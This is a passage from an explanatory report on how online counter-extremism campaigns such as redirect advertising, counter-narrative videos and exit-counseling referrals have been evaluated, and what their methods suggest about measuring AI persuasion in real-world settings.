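# What Online Counter-Extremism Campaigns Teach About Measuring Persuasion at Scale

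## What do counter-extremism campaigns try to change, and what counts as an effect?

Online counter-extremism campaigns use advertisements, videos, social media posts and private messages to turn people away from violent movements. Governments, charities and technology companies have run them for more than a decade, at first mainly in answer to the recruiting material of the Islamic State (ISIS). The campaigns work alongside the removal of extremist material by platforms, which has limits of its own. VOX-Pol's *Where next for online P/CVE?* (2026) describes how banned material moves to less regulated sites, while other material that may draw people in is legal and stays up. (VOX-Pol is a research network on online extremism, and P/CVE stands for preventing and countering violent extremism.)

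The early campaigns were based on the theory that a violent ideology draws recruits, so a message that discredits the ideology should reduce recruitment. *Do counter-narratives actually reduce violent extremism?*, a commentary from the Washington research institution Brookings, gives less flattering reasons for the campaigns' popularity. Messaging is concrete and quick, and it keeps attention on the extremists and away from the conduct of governments. Officials also believed that they could measure messaging more easily than work on the grievances behind recruitment, but that belief has not held up well.

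### The campaigns and their audiences

Practitioners sort audiences by how close they are to violence. *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group Part 2* (2021), from GIFCT, a counter-terrorism forum of technology companies, calls the broad public "upstream", people at some risk of recruitment "midstream", and those closest to violence "downstream". Bystanders, such as friends and relatives, form a separate audience. The downstream group matters most but is the smallest, so it is hard to find and study.

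In redirect advertising, campaigners buy ads against search terms that suggest an interest in extremist material. People who search for those terms see a link to opposing content or to a support service. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, for instance, the company Moonshot aimed calming content and mindfulness exercises at people who showed an interest in armed militias.

Counter-narrative videos usually aim at a broader audience. A counter-narrative challenges the claims or the appeal of an extremist group, often through a former member who describes life inside it. An alternative narrative offers something positive instead. The distinction is not firm in practice, and Tuck and Reynolds (2018) use "counter-narrative" for both in *The Counter-Narrative Monitoring and Evaluation Handbook*. For *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns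 targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) collected every public evaluation they could find of live campaigns of either kind, which came to 30 reports on 25 campaigns. Twenty-one of the campaigns opposed only Islamist or jihadist extremism, and 14 addressed young people. The evaluators never stated a target audience for eight of them.

Counterspeech is a reply or message meant to reduce hateful speech without removing it. Its audience includes people who post hate and bystanders who read it. When far-right accounts promoted the hashtag #StopIslam, opponents flooded it with infographics and memes. The German campaign Hass Hilft ("Hate Helps") answered hateful comments with donations to charity. It raised more than €10,000, but that total doesn't show whether anyone posted less hate.

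One-to-one conversations are far more selective. In Counter Conversations, a project of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), former extremists and counselors wrote directly to Facebook users who showed clear signs of radicalization. In a one-to-one pilot that GIFCT lists, about 10% of contacts became sustained conversations. Exit programs, which operate in countries including Sweden, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, help people already involved in extremism leave it, mostly through offline support. Their staff distinguish deradicalization (giving up extremist beliefs) from disengagement (giving up extremist activity), and either can happen without the other.

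### The chain from a message to less violence

Every online campaign assumes roughly the same sequence. A platform shows the message to the right person, who notices it, clicks, and watches enough to take it in. The content then changes the person's attitude, the attitude changes their behavior, and across many such people violence falls. Some steps can be skipped, since some videos play without a click and some people leave movements with their beliefs intact. But a campaign that fails at an early step has little chance of reducing violence, and evaluators have found failures throughout the sequence.

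The first problem is reaching the intended audience. Treacy and colleagues describe a campaign for young people in which 51% of website visitors were over 35, and another for Sunni Muslims whose comments came mostly from Shia Muslims. In eight evaluations, the viewers appeared to oppose extremist violence already, or probably did, so the message had little to change. To stop extremists from exploiting their advertising tools, platforms do not let advertisers select extremist groups as "interests", so campaigners must use cruder proxies.

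Noticing and clicking come next. Extreme Dialogue, a series of short films about radicalization, had a click-through rate of 0.5%, or one click for every 200 times a platform displayed the ad. GIFCT says the ad may have reached the wrong audience or been unappealing, but the click-through rate alone doesn't show which. A click or a "view" also doesn't mean that the viewer took in the message. One video campaign against ISIS counted 604,000 views, but people watched on average about 13% of the video when it played automatically and 31% when they chose to click on it.

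Even if the right person watches to the end, they may distrust the sender. In five of the evaluations reviewed by Treacy and colleagues, people expressed anger or suspicion toward a campaign's sponsors or channels, and some called the material anti-Islamic propaganda. Viewers may also agree with the message without changing in any other way. In one experiment in the same review, people who received a campaign's messages agreed with them more than the control group did, but the evaluators found no significant link between that agreement and any outcome related to extremism. Only three of the 30 reports tried to directly measure changes in attitudes toward extremism or extremist groups.

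Inferring behavior from attitudes is no safer, and the clearest recent evidence comes from outside counter-extremism. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for real petitions. The conversations increased both support for the petitions and the number of signatures. But across 15 versions of the experiment, a version's effect on opinion had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on signatures. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result still makes it risky to rank messages by their effect on opinion and assume that their effects on behavior will follow the same order.

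The final link, from behavior to violence, is almost impossible to observe because attacks are so rare. Brookings adds that researchers have not shown that extremist propaganda causes violence. If it is a minor cause, a campaign could completely defeat the propaganda and still prevent very little violence.

### Effects and counterfactuals

Henry Tuck of ISD sorts campaign results into awareness, engagement and impact. Awareness is how many people saw the content and who they were. Engagement is how they responded to it, through likes, shares, comments and replies. Impact is a measurable change in knowledge, attitudes or behavior that an evaluator can attribute to the campaign. Tuck suggests that awareness and engagement figures, properly analyzed, help to reveal impact. These figures can rule out an impact, for example when nobody watched a video, but they can't establish one, because attributing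 a change to the campaign requires evidence that platform dashboards don't contain.

Measuring a campaign's effect requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have thought and done over the same period without the campaign. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If interest in ISIS videos falls during a campaign, it might have fallen anyway, because the group was losing territory or because a platform deleted the videos. The best available substitute is random assignment, in which chance decides who receives the message. With enough people, the group that receives it and the group that doesn't are alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference between them comes from the message or from luck. A field experiment uses random assignment in the setting where people would normally encounter the message.

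Suppose that 20,000 people search for extremist material. Researchers randomly assign half of them to an ad that leads to a counter-narrative video and the other half to an ordinary shoe ad. A month later, the researchers count how many people in each group visited an extremist forum.

| Group | People | Visited the forum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe ad (control) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Video ad | 10,000 | 1,900 | 19% |
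| Video ad, watched the video | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Video ad, did not watch | 9,000 | 1,850 | 20.6% |

The intent-to-treat effect compares everyone in the video group with everyone in the control group, whether or not they watched. Here it is a fall of 1 percentage point, from 20% to 19%. A funder needs this number to know what the ad achieves as people really encounter it.

The effect on those reached is the effect the video had on the people who watched it. Only 10% of the video group did, so if the whole difference came from them, the effect on them was a fall of 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 points. This calculation is valid only if the ad did nothing to people who ignored it and nobody in the control group saw the video. The first condition can fail because an ad that hints "we know what you searched for" might annoy people who never click, an example of reactance, which is resistance to being pushed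 to change one's mind. The second can fail too. In three of the comparative evaluations that Treacy and colleagues examined, the control group may also have encountered the campaign.

A campaign without a control group would have only the last two rows of the table. It would compare viewers with non-viewers, 5% against 20.6%, and report a fall of more than 15 points. That overstates the video's effect by half, because people willing to watch such a video were already less drawn to the forum.

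### Null results, intervals and power

The 1-point fall may itself be luck, because two groups of 10,000 people would rarely behave identically even without an ad. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Here the interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.1. Because it includes zero, this is a null result, meaning researchers cannot distinguish the ad from one that does nothing. For the people who watched the ad, the corresponding interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1.

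The video may still have worked, because the interval is also compatible with an effect twice as large as the estimate. The trial had low statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the ad cuts forum visits by 1 point, a trial with these 20,000 people would detect it only about 43% of the time. Low reach explains much of this. Nine-tenths of the video group never saw the video, which diluted any effect it had on the group's results.

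Other null results are more informative. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) coached 43 elite debaters for about eight hours, using the AI system that had beaten them at changing people's minds. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5. This null result makes a gain of four or five points implausible, but a gain of two remains possible. The width of the interval therefore matters more than whether the result is called null. However, an interval accounts only for chance variation. With enough data, the faulty comparison of viewers with non-viewers would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

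### The comparison with AI persuasion

Researchers on AI persuasion have run many large randomized experiments, which counter-extremism research lacks, but nearly all used paid volunteers online. Counter-extremism research has far more data from ordinary life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, finds good laboratory evidence that AI systems can change beliefs but limited evidence about their effectiveness in ordinary life, which is the main concern. Google DeepMind (2026) includes a similar caution in its own laboratory study of manipulation.

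In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They note that most AI experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. In the study with the debaters, a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, far more attention than most counter-extremism videos got. Counter-extremism campaigners have always struggled to get people to receive their messages, and their record shows how much of an effect can be lost at that step.

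Counter-extremism campaigns are a better guide to methods for measuring AI persuasion than to the results to expect. They address people who have reason to reject the message or, when the targeting fails, people who already agree with it. Both audiences push the measured effect toward zero, so a null result with ISIS sympathizers is weak evidence about undecided voters. Terrorist attacks are also too rare to use as an outcome in an experiment, while votes, donations and purchases are common, so some field tests of AI persuasion should be easier than any the campaigners could run.

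A counter-extremism campaign is meant to do its audience good, so researchers can usually justify showing it to a random half of a group. They could not justify doing the same with harmful lies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ethical concerns among the obstacles to realistic tests. It also notes that experts disagree about where to draw the line between legitimate persuasion and manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness. Manipulators can use deception that most campaigners would rule out, so a benign campaign's results may understate what a malicious one could do.

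The medium also differs, since most of the campaigns broadcast short videos, while a chatbot holds a conversation that its users often start. The closest counterpart is the one-to-one messaging of Counter Conversations, which GIFCT considered promising but too labor-intensive to expand without further investment, though labor is not much of a constraint for an AI system.

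## What did evaluations of redirect advertising measure?

The best-known form of redirect advertising is the Redirect Method. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, piloted it in 2015 and 2016, with Moonshot running the English-language ads and Quantum Communications the Arabic ones. Moonshot has since used it in more than 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* (2023), an entry in an EU collection of prevention practices. YouTube and Facebook have built versions into their search functions. Evaluators have counted displays, clicks, minutes of video and, more recently, conversations with counselors. None of the main evaluations compared searchers who saw an ad with similar searchers who did not.

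### How the method works

A redirect campaign begins with a list of search terms. At the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016), Yasmin Green of Jigsaw explained how her team made the first list. Researchers studied ISIS's recruiting themes and interviewed former members and supporters, looking for terms that sympathizers use but merely curious people do not. The list included ISIS slogans and deferential terms for the group. It also included the names of ISIS's media outlets, because the sympathizers Green interviewed distrusted mainstream news.

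Later lists followed the same logic. In a 2019 campaign in the United States, a search for *The Turner Diaries*, a novel popular among white supremacists, did not trigger an ad, but a search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did. The campaigners took the second search as a sign that the person wanted to read the book, though a student writing an essay on it might well type the same thing.

The campaigners then write the ads. On a search page, these appear above the ordinary results without replacing them. The pilot also used image ads on other websites and video ads on YouTube. Ross Frenett of Moonshot told the Brookings audience that ads drew the most clicks when they looked as if they might lead to ISIS material. Some had click-through rates above 10%, while dull or openly anti-ISIS ads could fall below 1%. Moonshot copied the successful ads and shut down the others. One video went slightly too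 far, and a few commenters asked whether it was an ad for ISIS. The click-through rate therefore depends partly on how well an ad hides its purpose, so a campaign can raise it without reaching people who are more open to a counter-narrative.

The ads lead to a playlist or a service. For the pilot, Jigsaw and its partners chose 116 existing videos by imams, defectors, citizen journalists and others, and Moonshot made only the ads and short trailers. Existing videos need careful vetting. In late 2020, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, sent searchers to a popular YouTube commentator who turned out to have a history of supporting anarchism. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021), more than 600 people may have watched the commentator's video after searching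 for content about armed groups. The campaign recorded 1,330 "engagements" in total. Moonshot learned of the problem from an anonymous complaint, since view counts don't depend on what a video contains.

Finally, the ad platform gives campaigners data on how often the ad appeared, how many people clicked, and how long they watched, with some information about their age, gender and location. If the ad leads to a website, campaigners can also see how long visitors stayed and which pages they opened. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's entry describes these data as enough for "rigorous evaluation of the campaign's impact". In Tuck's terms, though, they cover only awareness and engagement, and they usually end when the viewer closes the video or leaves the site.

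### The pilot and the RAND study

Over eight weeks, the pilot reached an estimated 320,000 people, and viewers watched more than 500,000 minutes of video, an average of about 94 seconds per person reached. The meaning of "reached" is unclear. The moderator at Brookings took it to mean that all 320,000 had clicked, and RSIS (2016), a school of international studies in Singapore, also described them as drawn to the videos. If many only saw an ad, fewer people watched the videos, and they watched for longer on average.

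Green acknowledged that Jigsaw couldn't measure how many people had decided against joining ISIS because of the campaign. The minutes people spent watching are also hard to interpret, because some viewers kept watching videos they had given a thumbs-down, which Frenett called "hate watching". *Anwar al-Awlaki*, by the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group critical of the program, describes one playlist that reached over 100,000 viewers as overwhelmingly unpopular, citing 57 dislikes. That many dislikes reveal very little about what 100,000 people thought, though the lack of a reaction from the other viewers isn't evidence that the videos persuaded them.

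Frenett promised a better evaluation of the second phase, which would cover far-right as well as jihadist searches in North America. Moonshot would use randomized tests and compare what targeted groups went on to watch with what similar untargeted groups watched. The results journalists reported from the US campaign in 2018 were again mostly about clicks. Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reports 1,300 clicks from 56,000 attempts, or 2.3%.

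Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation then published an outside assessment, *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism* (2018). It remains a standard reference, and an Australian Royal Commission (2026) took it in evidence this June. Helmus and Klein used the same kind of Google advertising data. According to a summary in the Chicago Policy Review, *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), people clicked on 3.2% of the ads displayed for jihadist searches and 2.2% of those for far-right searches, compared with an average of 3.2% for search ads generally. People who clicked watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. Helmus and Klein could not show whether anyone's beliefs or behavior changed.

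Comparisons with ordinary ads are weak, partly because they depend on which average is used. Axios called the campaign's 2.3% click rate a fifth better than the average search ad, which implies an average of about 1.9%. Against the average that RAND used, the same rate is more than a quarter worse. For the pilot, RSIS reported a click rate three times that of typical campaigns. More importantly, an ordinary advertiser can check clicks against sales, while the campaigners had no comparable measure. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's entry itself calls industry comparisons problematic because the goals are so different.

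RAND suggested that campaigners could add a phone number or link for viewers who want help, and could compare what people post online before and after clicking. That comparison would be seriously flawed without a control group. People probably search for extremist material and click on ads about it when their interest is unusually high, so their interest would often decline afterward no matter what they watched.

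The 2017 campaign also tested ads for mental-health services. Atkinson reported in *If you Google 'how to join ISIS'* that people who made far-right searches were 48% more likely than a comparison group to click on these ads. Axios put the figure at 115% for those making the most violent searches. Moonshot compared two groups who saw the same kind of ad, so the 48% describes a difference between the audiences, not the effect of the ad. It suggests that far-right searchers are more interested in psychological help than other people. It could also mean that they click on more ads of every sort, which Moonshot could have checked by showing both groups an ad for something unrelated. The 48% is also a relative difference, so if 2% of the comparison group clicked, about 3% of the far-right searchers did.

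### The 2019 campaign and the people behind the searches

From May to November 2019, the ADL, Moonshot and the Gen Next Foundation ran redirect ads in every county in the United States. Gen Next had also funded the 2017 campaign. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*, based on a discussion with two of the organizers, gives the fullest account. The campaign covered 17,134 keywords related to white supremacism and 85,327 related to Islamist extremism. Google displayed the ads more than 200,000 times, and they drew over 4,000 clicks from white supremacist searches and over 500 from Islamist ones. People who clicked from white supremacist searches watched 5,509 minutes of video and those from Islamist searches watched 534, or roughly a minute per click.

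The organizers acknowledged that they did not know whether the videos had changed anyone's mind. They argued instead that people had spent over 6,000 minutes on safe content that they could have spent on extremist content. But the ads left the ordinary search results in place, so a person could watch a minute of the counter-narrative and then return to the propaganda. Without the ads, others might have given up their search and watched something unrelated.

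The Counter Extremism Project provided a better argument for displacement while criticizing Google. In April 2018 it searched YouTube for phrases associated with Islamic extremism, and only 15 of the 710 videos it looked at could count as counter-narratives. This suggests that people making such searches would seldom find opposing material on their own, so an ad probably does add to what they see. The search doesn't show whether the ad replaces anything they would otherwise have watched.

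It is also uncertain who the searchers were. The organizers considered searches more revealing than social media posts because people who search have no audience to impress. That is reasonable, but people also search out of curiosity. The campaign's data from August 2019 illustrate the problem. After a gunman who had posted a white nationalist manifesto killed 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, displays of the white supremacism ads rose by 104% and clicks by 59%. The ADL's *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* presents the increase as a sign that the ads may have reduced the gunman's influence.

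A less encouraging explanation is that many of the new searchers were following the news and had no interest in a video about white heritage. That would fit the drop of about 22% in the click-through rate, which fell because displays rose faster than clicks. Displays rose even more in El Paso itself, by 192%. Some residents may have admired the gunman, but it seems more likely that most were trying to understand why someone had attacked their city. The keyword lists couldn't separate the two groups. Moonshot later conceded in *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* that nobody can infer a person's intent from a Google search.

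### From videos to counselors

Later versions of the method directed users to a person instead of a playlist. The best documented is Facebook's search module, described in Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2023), *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*. When users in the United States or Australia searched for one of 191 terms, such as the name of a neo-Nazi group, Facebook showed a notice that the term might be associated with dangerous groups. The notice linked to an exit organization, either Life After Hate in the United States or Exit Australia.

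Facebook hired Moonshot to evaluate the pilot, and Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme* follows users from the search to the exit organization's website. Moonshot had helped to invent the method, so the evaluation was not independent, though it published unflattering numbers. Gizmodo Australia reported that 57,523 notices led to 2,288 clicks and 25 conversations.

Moonshot's Canadian pilot of 2021–22 produced strikingly similar numbers. It advertised free, confidential counseling to people who searched for violent far-right or "incel" material or watched it on YouTube. (Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men in an online subculture that blames women for their loneliness.)

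| | Facebook search module | Canadian pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2019 to March 2020 | Six months in 2021–22 |
| Displays | 57,523 | 44,508 |
| Clicks or site visits | 2,288 (4.0%) | 786 (1.8%) |
| Conversations | 25 | 22 |
| Displays per conversation | About 2,300 | About 2,000 |

Four of the 22 Canadians registered with a service and stayed in contact for several months. Counselors reported that at least one person who had first described violent impulses found "positive, hopeful alternatives for the future". They also said that not everyone who wrote to them was at high risk, and loneliness was the most common complaint. Of the 786 visitors to the counseling sites, Moonshot links 39 to high-risk searches and 26 to influential incel channels. It reports little about the remaining visitors, who make up over 90% of the total.

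In the Canadian report, ads that mentioned isolation had an average click-through rate of 2.4%, twice that of ads on other themes, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few clicks, a campaigner who keeps the ad with the best rate may be choosing one that did well by chance.

Facebook extended its module to Germany and Indonesia, and then to Pakistan and the UK, as Osman (2022) announced in *Expanding Counterspeech Initiatives Into Pakistan and the UK*. Coverage depends on each language's keyword list. In *Facebook's Search Interventions*, High tested the site's warnings about violence, drugs and sexual content, and found that English searches triggered them far more often than Spanish ones. A low number of referrals in a country may therefore reflect a poor keyword list rather than a lack of extremists.

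### Referrals from chatbots

People now bring grievances to chatbots as well as to search engines, and a chatbot usually gets far more information than a few search terms provide. AI companies act on some of these conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's own count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown, so the number involving extremism is unknown. It also said it was working with mental-health and violence-prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier, and planned to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence.

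A referral to the police is very different from an offer of confidential help. It is unclear whether any AI company routinely refers users to exit organizations when they express extremist intent, as Facebook did, or whether anyone has evaluated such referrals. Human review is unlikely to make up for any lack of referrals, since the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

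The closest thing to an evaluation tested the chatbots rather than their users. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed an adviser to the Christchurch Call Foundation, which tested 11 chatbots for radicalization risk. This kind of test can identify a chatbot that responds badly to an angry user. To learn whether an offer of counseling helps, researchers would have to follow real users. They could learn little more from a count of referrals than Moonshot could from its 25 conversations.

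### The case for counting reach and uptake

Practitioners have a good answer to some of this criticism. Most people who see the ads are students, journalists or merely curious and don't need help, so even a campaign that works should have a tiny rate of uptake. The few who do need help are very hard to find in any other way. People can ignore the ads, which remove no content, and most of the cost is in setting up the campaign and buying the advertising. The ADL and Moonshot argue that the United States puts minuscule effort into prevention compared with surveillance and arrests. On this view, 25 conversations with people who searched for neo-Nazi groups are worth having, even if nobody can prove what effect they had.

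The argument is much stronger for counseling than for videos. Watching a minute of video matters only if it changes the viewer, and nobody has measured whether it does. A conversation with a counselor is a service that someone chose to use. It is also fairly easy to credit to the ad, since few people who search for "1488 tattoos" (1488 is a neo-Nazi code) would otherwise have visited a counseling website that evening. Some might have found the service later, but probably not many.

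Uptake doesn't show whether the counseling helped. If it didn't, more referrals only waste counselors' limited time. The team in Ontario said it could not cope if all 15 of its contacts wrote on the same day. A funder who accepts uptake as a result therefore relies on separate evidence that the service works.

### How to randomize the ads

Randomized trials of redirect advertising are feasible. Braddock (2020), in *Experimentation & Quasi-Experimentation in CVE* (countering violent extremism), observes that experiments are rare in terrorism research, though routine elsewhere in social science. Search advertising is well suited to experiments because the campaigner already decides which searches trigger an ad, where and when, and can randomize each of these choices.

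The organizers of the 2019 campaign, which covered 3,142 counties, could have run the ads in a random half of the counties and compared later searches for extremist material, or calls to exit organizations, with those in the other half. This would not have required tracking individuals, but any effect could have been hard to detect. The white supremacism ads had 179,684 displays and 4,295 clicks, or about 57 displays and fewer than two clicks per county. If every click had prevented one later search, searches would have fallen by only about 2.4%, while a single attack doubled the number of displays nationwide. Pairing counties with similar search histories and randomizing within each pair would reduce the noise, but perhaps not by enough.

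Campaigners could randomize by keyword, showing the ad for a random half of the keywords. This works well for measuring immediate outcomes, such as whether the searcher goes on to click an extremist result on the same page, but badly for later outcomes, because one person may search for several terms and so belong to both groups, a form of spillover. Assigning related terms to the same group, such as all the songs of one white supremacist band, would reduce the overlap.

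Evaluators could run the ads on randomly chosen days and count contacts with a counseling service each day. Comparing the weeks before and after a launch would be much less reliable. In the Canadian pilot, over 80% of the contacts came in the last two months, for reasons that may have had little to do with the ads. Randomizing the days would spread such trends evenly across days with and without ads. However, a person who sees an ad on Monday may not write to the service until Thursday, so longer blocks with gaps between them would be safer than single days.

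**Randomizing by person** is the cleanest design, but it needs the platform's cooperation. Google or Facebook would randomize users, as in the earlier shoe ad example, and record each time a user in the control group would have seen the redirect ad. Researchers could then compare only people who made the relevant searches.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the shoe-ad example, 20% of the control group visited the forum, and the video cut visits by 10 percentage points among those who watched it. If only 2.4% of people click, as in 2019, the intent-to-treat effect shrinks to 0.24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 870,000 people split evenly between the two groups, more than twice the audience of the original pilot. The 10-point effect is also a generous assumption for a video that people watch for about a minute.

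A trial of uptake could be far smaller. If the Canadian pilot had included a control group of the same size, and five people in it had contacted the counselors on their own, the difference between 22 contacts and five would be very hard to attribute to chance.

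## Do counter-narrative campaigns change extremist attitudes?

Evaluators of counter-narrative campaigns have asked people what they think more often than evaluators of redirect advertising have, but they have seldom asked about extremism itself. Treacy and colleagues reviewed 30 reports, three of which directly measured attitudes toward extremism. Two of those found no significant difference, and in the third some attitudes improved while others got worse. None of the 30 reports measured behavior, but researchers did in a trial of celebrity videos on X in Nigeria.

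Treacy and colleagues rated each report for relevance, reliability, validity and applicability, and averaged the ratings. They scored 21 reports low, eight moderate and one high. Many evaluators relied on social media metrics, described their samples poorly or analyzed comments superficially. In 14 reports, the evaluators overstated their conclusions or drew ones that didn't fit the results.

The scores also reflect matters such as clear writing and ethics procedures, so they do not rank the studies by how well they measured an effect. A 2016 pilot without a control group scored moderate, while a randomized trial of a Nigerian radio show scored low. Only four of the 30 reports describe randomized trials, all published since 2020, and these are the best evidence on whether campaigns change minds. The 25 campaigns probably make such work look more effective than it is, because sponsors have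 little reason to publish failures.

### The 2016 pilot

*The Impact of Counter-Narratives* (Silverman, Stewart and colleagues) evaluated three campaigns that ISD launched in October 2015 with help from Jigsaw, Facebook and Twitter. Average Mohamed made cartoons for young Somalis. ExitUSA, run by Life After Hate, urged white supremacists to leave their movement. Harakat-ut-Taleem opposed Taliban recruitment in Pakistan. ISD's network invented it as a front for a local company that wanted to stay anonymous. The three campaigns' 15 videos drew over 378,000 views, 20,000 likes, shares and other engagements, and 480 comments.

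ISD hypothesized that a little money and guidance could "dramatically improve" a campaign's awareness, engagement and impact, and Silverman and colleagues wrote that the results supported this "in a highly compelling way". That is fair for awareness. ExitUSA, for example, tripled its Twitter followers, though Harakat-ut-Taleem finished with only six YouTube subscribers. But the pilot used an unusual definition of "impact" that included sustained exchanges in the comments, whether constructive or antagonistic. A neo-Nazi who kept coming back to argue therefore counted as evidence of impact, even if he left more committed than before.

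We can't tell from the comments which campaign did better without knowing what the commenters believed beforehand. According to Treacy and colleagues, 66% of Average Mohamed's 305 comments were supportive, compared with 32% of ExitUSA's 139. The evaluators counted tagging a friend as support, which inflates both figures. ExitUSA's lower share could be a good sign, because it suggests that the videos reached people who disagreed with them.

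The pilot's most persuasive result is that eight people contacted ExitUSA to ask for help "getting away from hate". As with the counseling referrals described earlier, the campaign deserves credit for the contact, but the evidence that it changed anyone's mind is weaker. Silverman and colleagues describe these people as already deradicalizing, so the videos may have shown them where to find help rather than persuaded them to leave.

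### The studies that asked about extremism

The oldest of the three direct measurements is Daniel Aldrich's 2014 study of radio programs that the US aid agency USAID funded in Africa. Aldrich matched people who had the programming with similar people who didn't, rather than randomizing. Treacy and colleagues report that the programs were associated with more support for peace and tolerance (by 0.43 points) and more civic engagement (by 0.40), but not with any significant difference in views of al-Qaeda.

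That null result is weak evidence. The interval around the 0.43 estimate ran from 0.06 to 0.80, a margin of 0.37 either way. If Aldrich measured views of al-Qaeda on a similar scale and with similar precision, the study could have missed an effect nearly as large as the ones it detected. Aldrich also couldn't link individuals to the programs they had heard, and described the sample as fairly moderate to begin with.

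Rezarta Bilali's trial in Burkina Faso is much stronger, and is the one that Treacy and colleagues scored high. Bilali (2019), in *'Voices for Peace' Impact Evaluation of a Radio Drama*, worked in a province with armed groups active nearby, some of them affiliated with al-Qaeda. Bilali surveyed 22 people in each of 132 villages and districts, then randomly chose which villages would hear the drama *Wuro Potal*. Participants there were invited to weekly listening sessions for 12 weeks, covering 52 episodes. The other villages carried on as usual. Bilali surveyed everyone again within a month of the last session. The journal version, *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention* (2022), reports 2,904 participants.

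People in the listening villages were slightly less inclined to justify violence. Their average score was 1.42, against 1.47 in the control villages, with a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drama had no effect. Calculated from those figures, the confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 0.09 points. A summary on DRG Links, a website about democracy and governance aid, calls the effect "very small". If the scale starts at 1, as such scales often do, most villagers already rejected violence, so the drama could improve their views only a little.

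Treacy and colleagues nevertheless count this trial among those that found no difference in extremism, apparently because they treat justifying violence as a separate outcome. This affects their main conclusion, because someone who considers justifying violence central to violent extremism would describe the three studies as one null result, one very small improvement and one mixed result.

The drama had a larger effect on attitudes toward helping the police. In the listening villages, 63.3% said they intended to collaborate with the police, compared with 57.8% in the control villages. But trust in the police did not change, nor did the belief that collaboration would make anyone safer. The drama may have persuaded people that they had a duty to help a force they still distrusted. Listeners may also have learned which answer the organizers wanted, since the control villages received no program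 and participants probably knew which group they were in. A control drama on an unrelated subject would have helped separate these explanations.

Bilali argues that the design may have understated the drama's effects. Participants heard the episodes before their neighbors could, so the show had less chance to start conversations or shift what the village considered normal. But the organized sessions probably produced far more listening than a broadcast would. The trial is therefore good evidence of the drama's effect on people who hear it, but much weaker evidence of what broadcasting it would achieve.

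*Challenging extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2023) addressed the question more directly, with a randomized trial of whether counter-narratives made jihadist ideology less attractive to Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. The effects on extremism were mixed. Compared with the control group, one group that received counter-narratives showed less reactance and another showed more. As noted earlier, agreement with the messages rose, but without any clear link to views on extremism.

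If the researchers had pooled the two groups, the opposite effects on reactance could have canceled out. But the messages may not have caused these differences. Treacy and colleagues could not tell how Bélanger and colleagues randomized participants, and the trial had no baseline survey to show whether the groups were similar at the start.

An experiment with 886 American Muslims compared nine counter-narratives, which varied in their source and content, with a control message. Overall, the counter-narratives slightly reduced support for ISIS, but they increased it among people at greater risk of radicalization. Findings about subgroups often fail to replicate. If this one replicates, a campaign could reduce its audience's average support for extremism while increasing support among the few people it most needs to reach.

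### RAND's trials in Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines

The US State Department asked RAND to use randomized designs to test campaigns in three countries. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* describes the Indonesian study as the first randomized trial of a social media campaign in the field. The three campaigns promoted tolerance, mentoring or good governance, on the theory that these make extremism less appealing. None focused on arguing against an extremist group.

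For *Countering Violent Extremism in Indonesia*, Bodine-Baron, Marrone and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,570 young people through Facebook ads. They randomly assigned some to view posts from a campaign with hashtags meaning "I am your friend" and "Aren't you tired?", and others to view ordinary advertisements and public service announcements. The campaign group recognized and liked the posts about as much as the control group did the advertisements, so failure to notice the message can't explain the disappointing results.

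The campaign's one reported success was on attitudes toward promoting inclusivity online. The difference arose because the control group's attitudes suddenly dropped, while the campaign group's did not rise. The campaign could have protected its viewers from some event that soured attitudes across Indonesia, but a change in who responded is at least as plausible. Bodine-Baron and colleagues call the drop "unusual", and the people who answered later surveys did not closely resemble the original sample.

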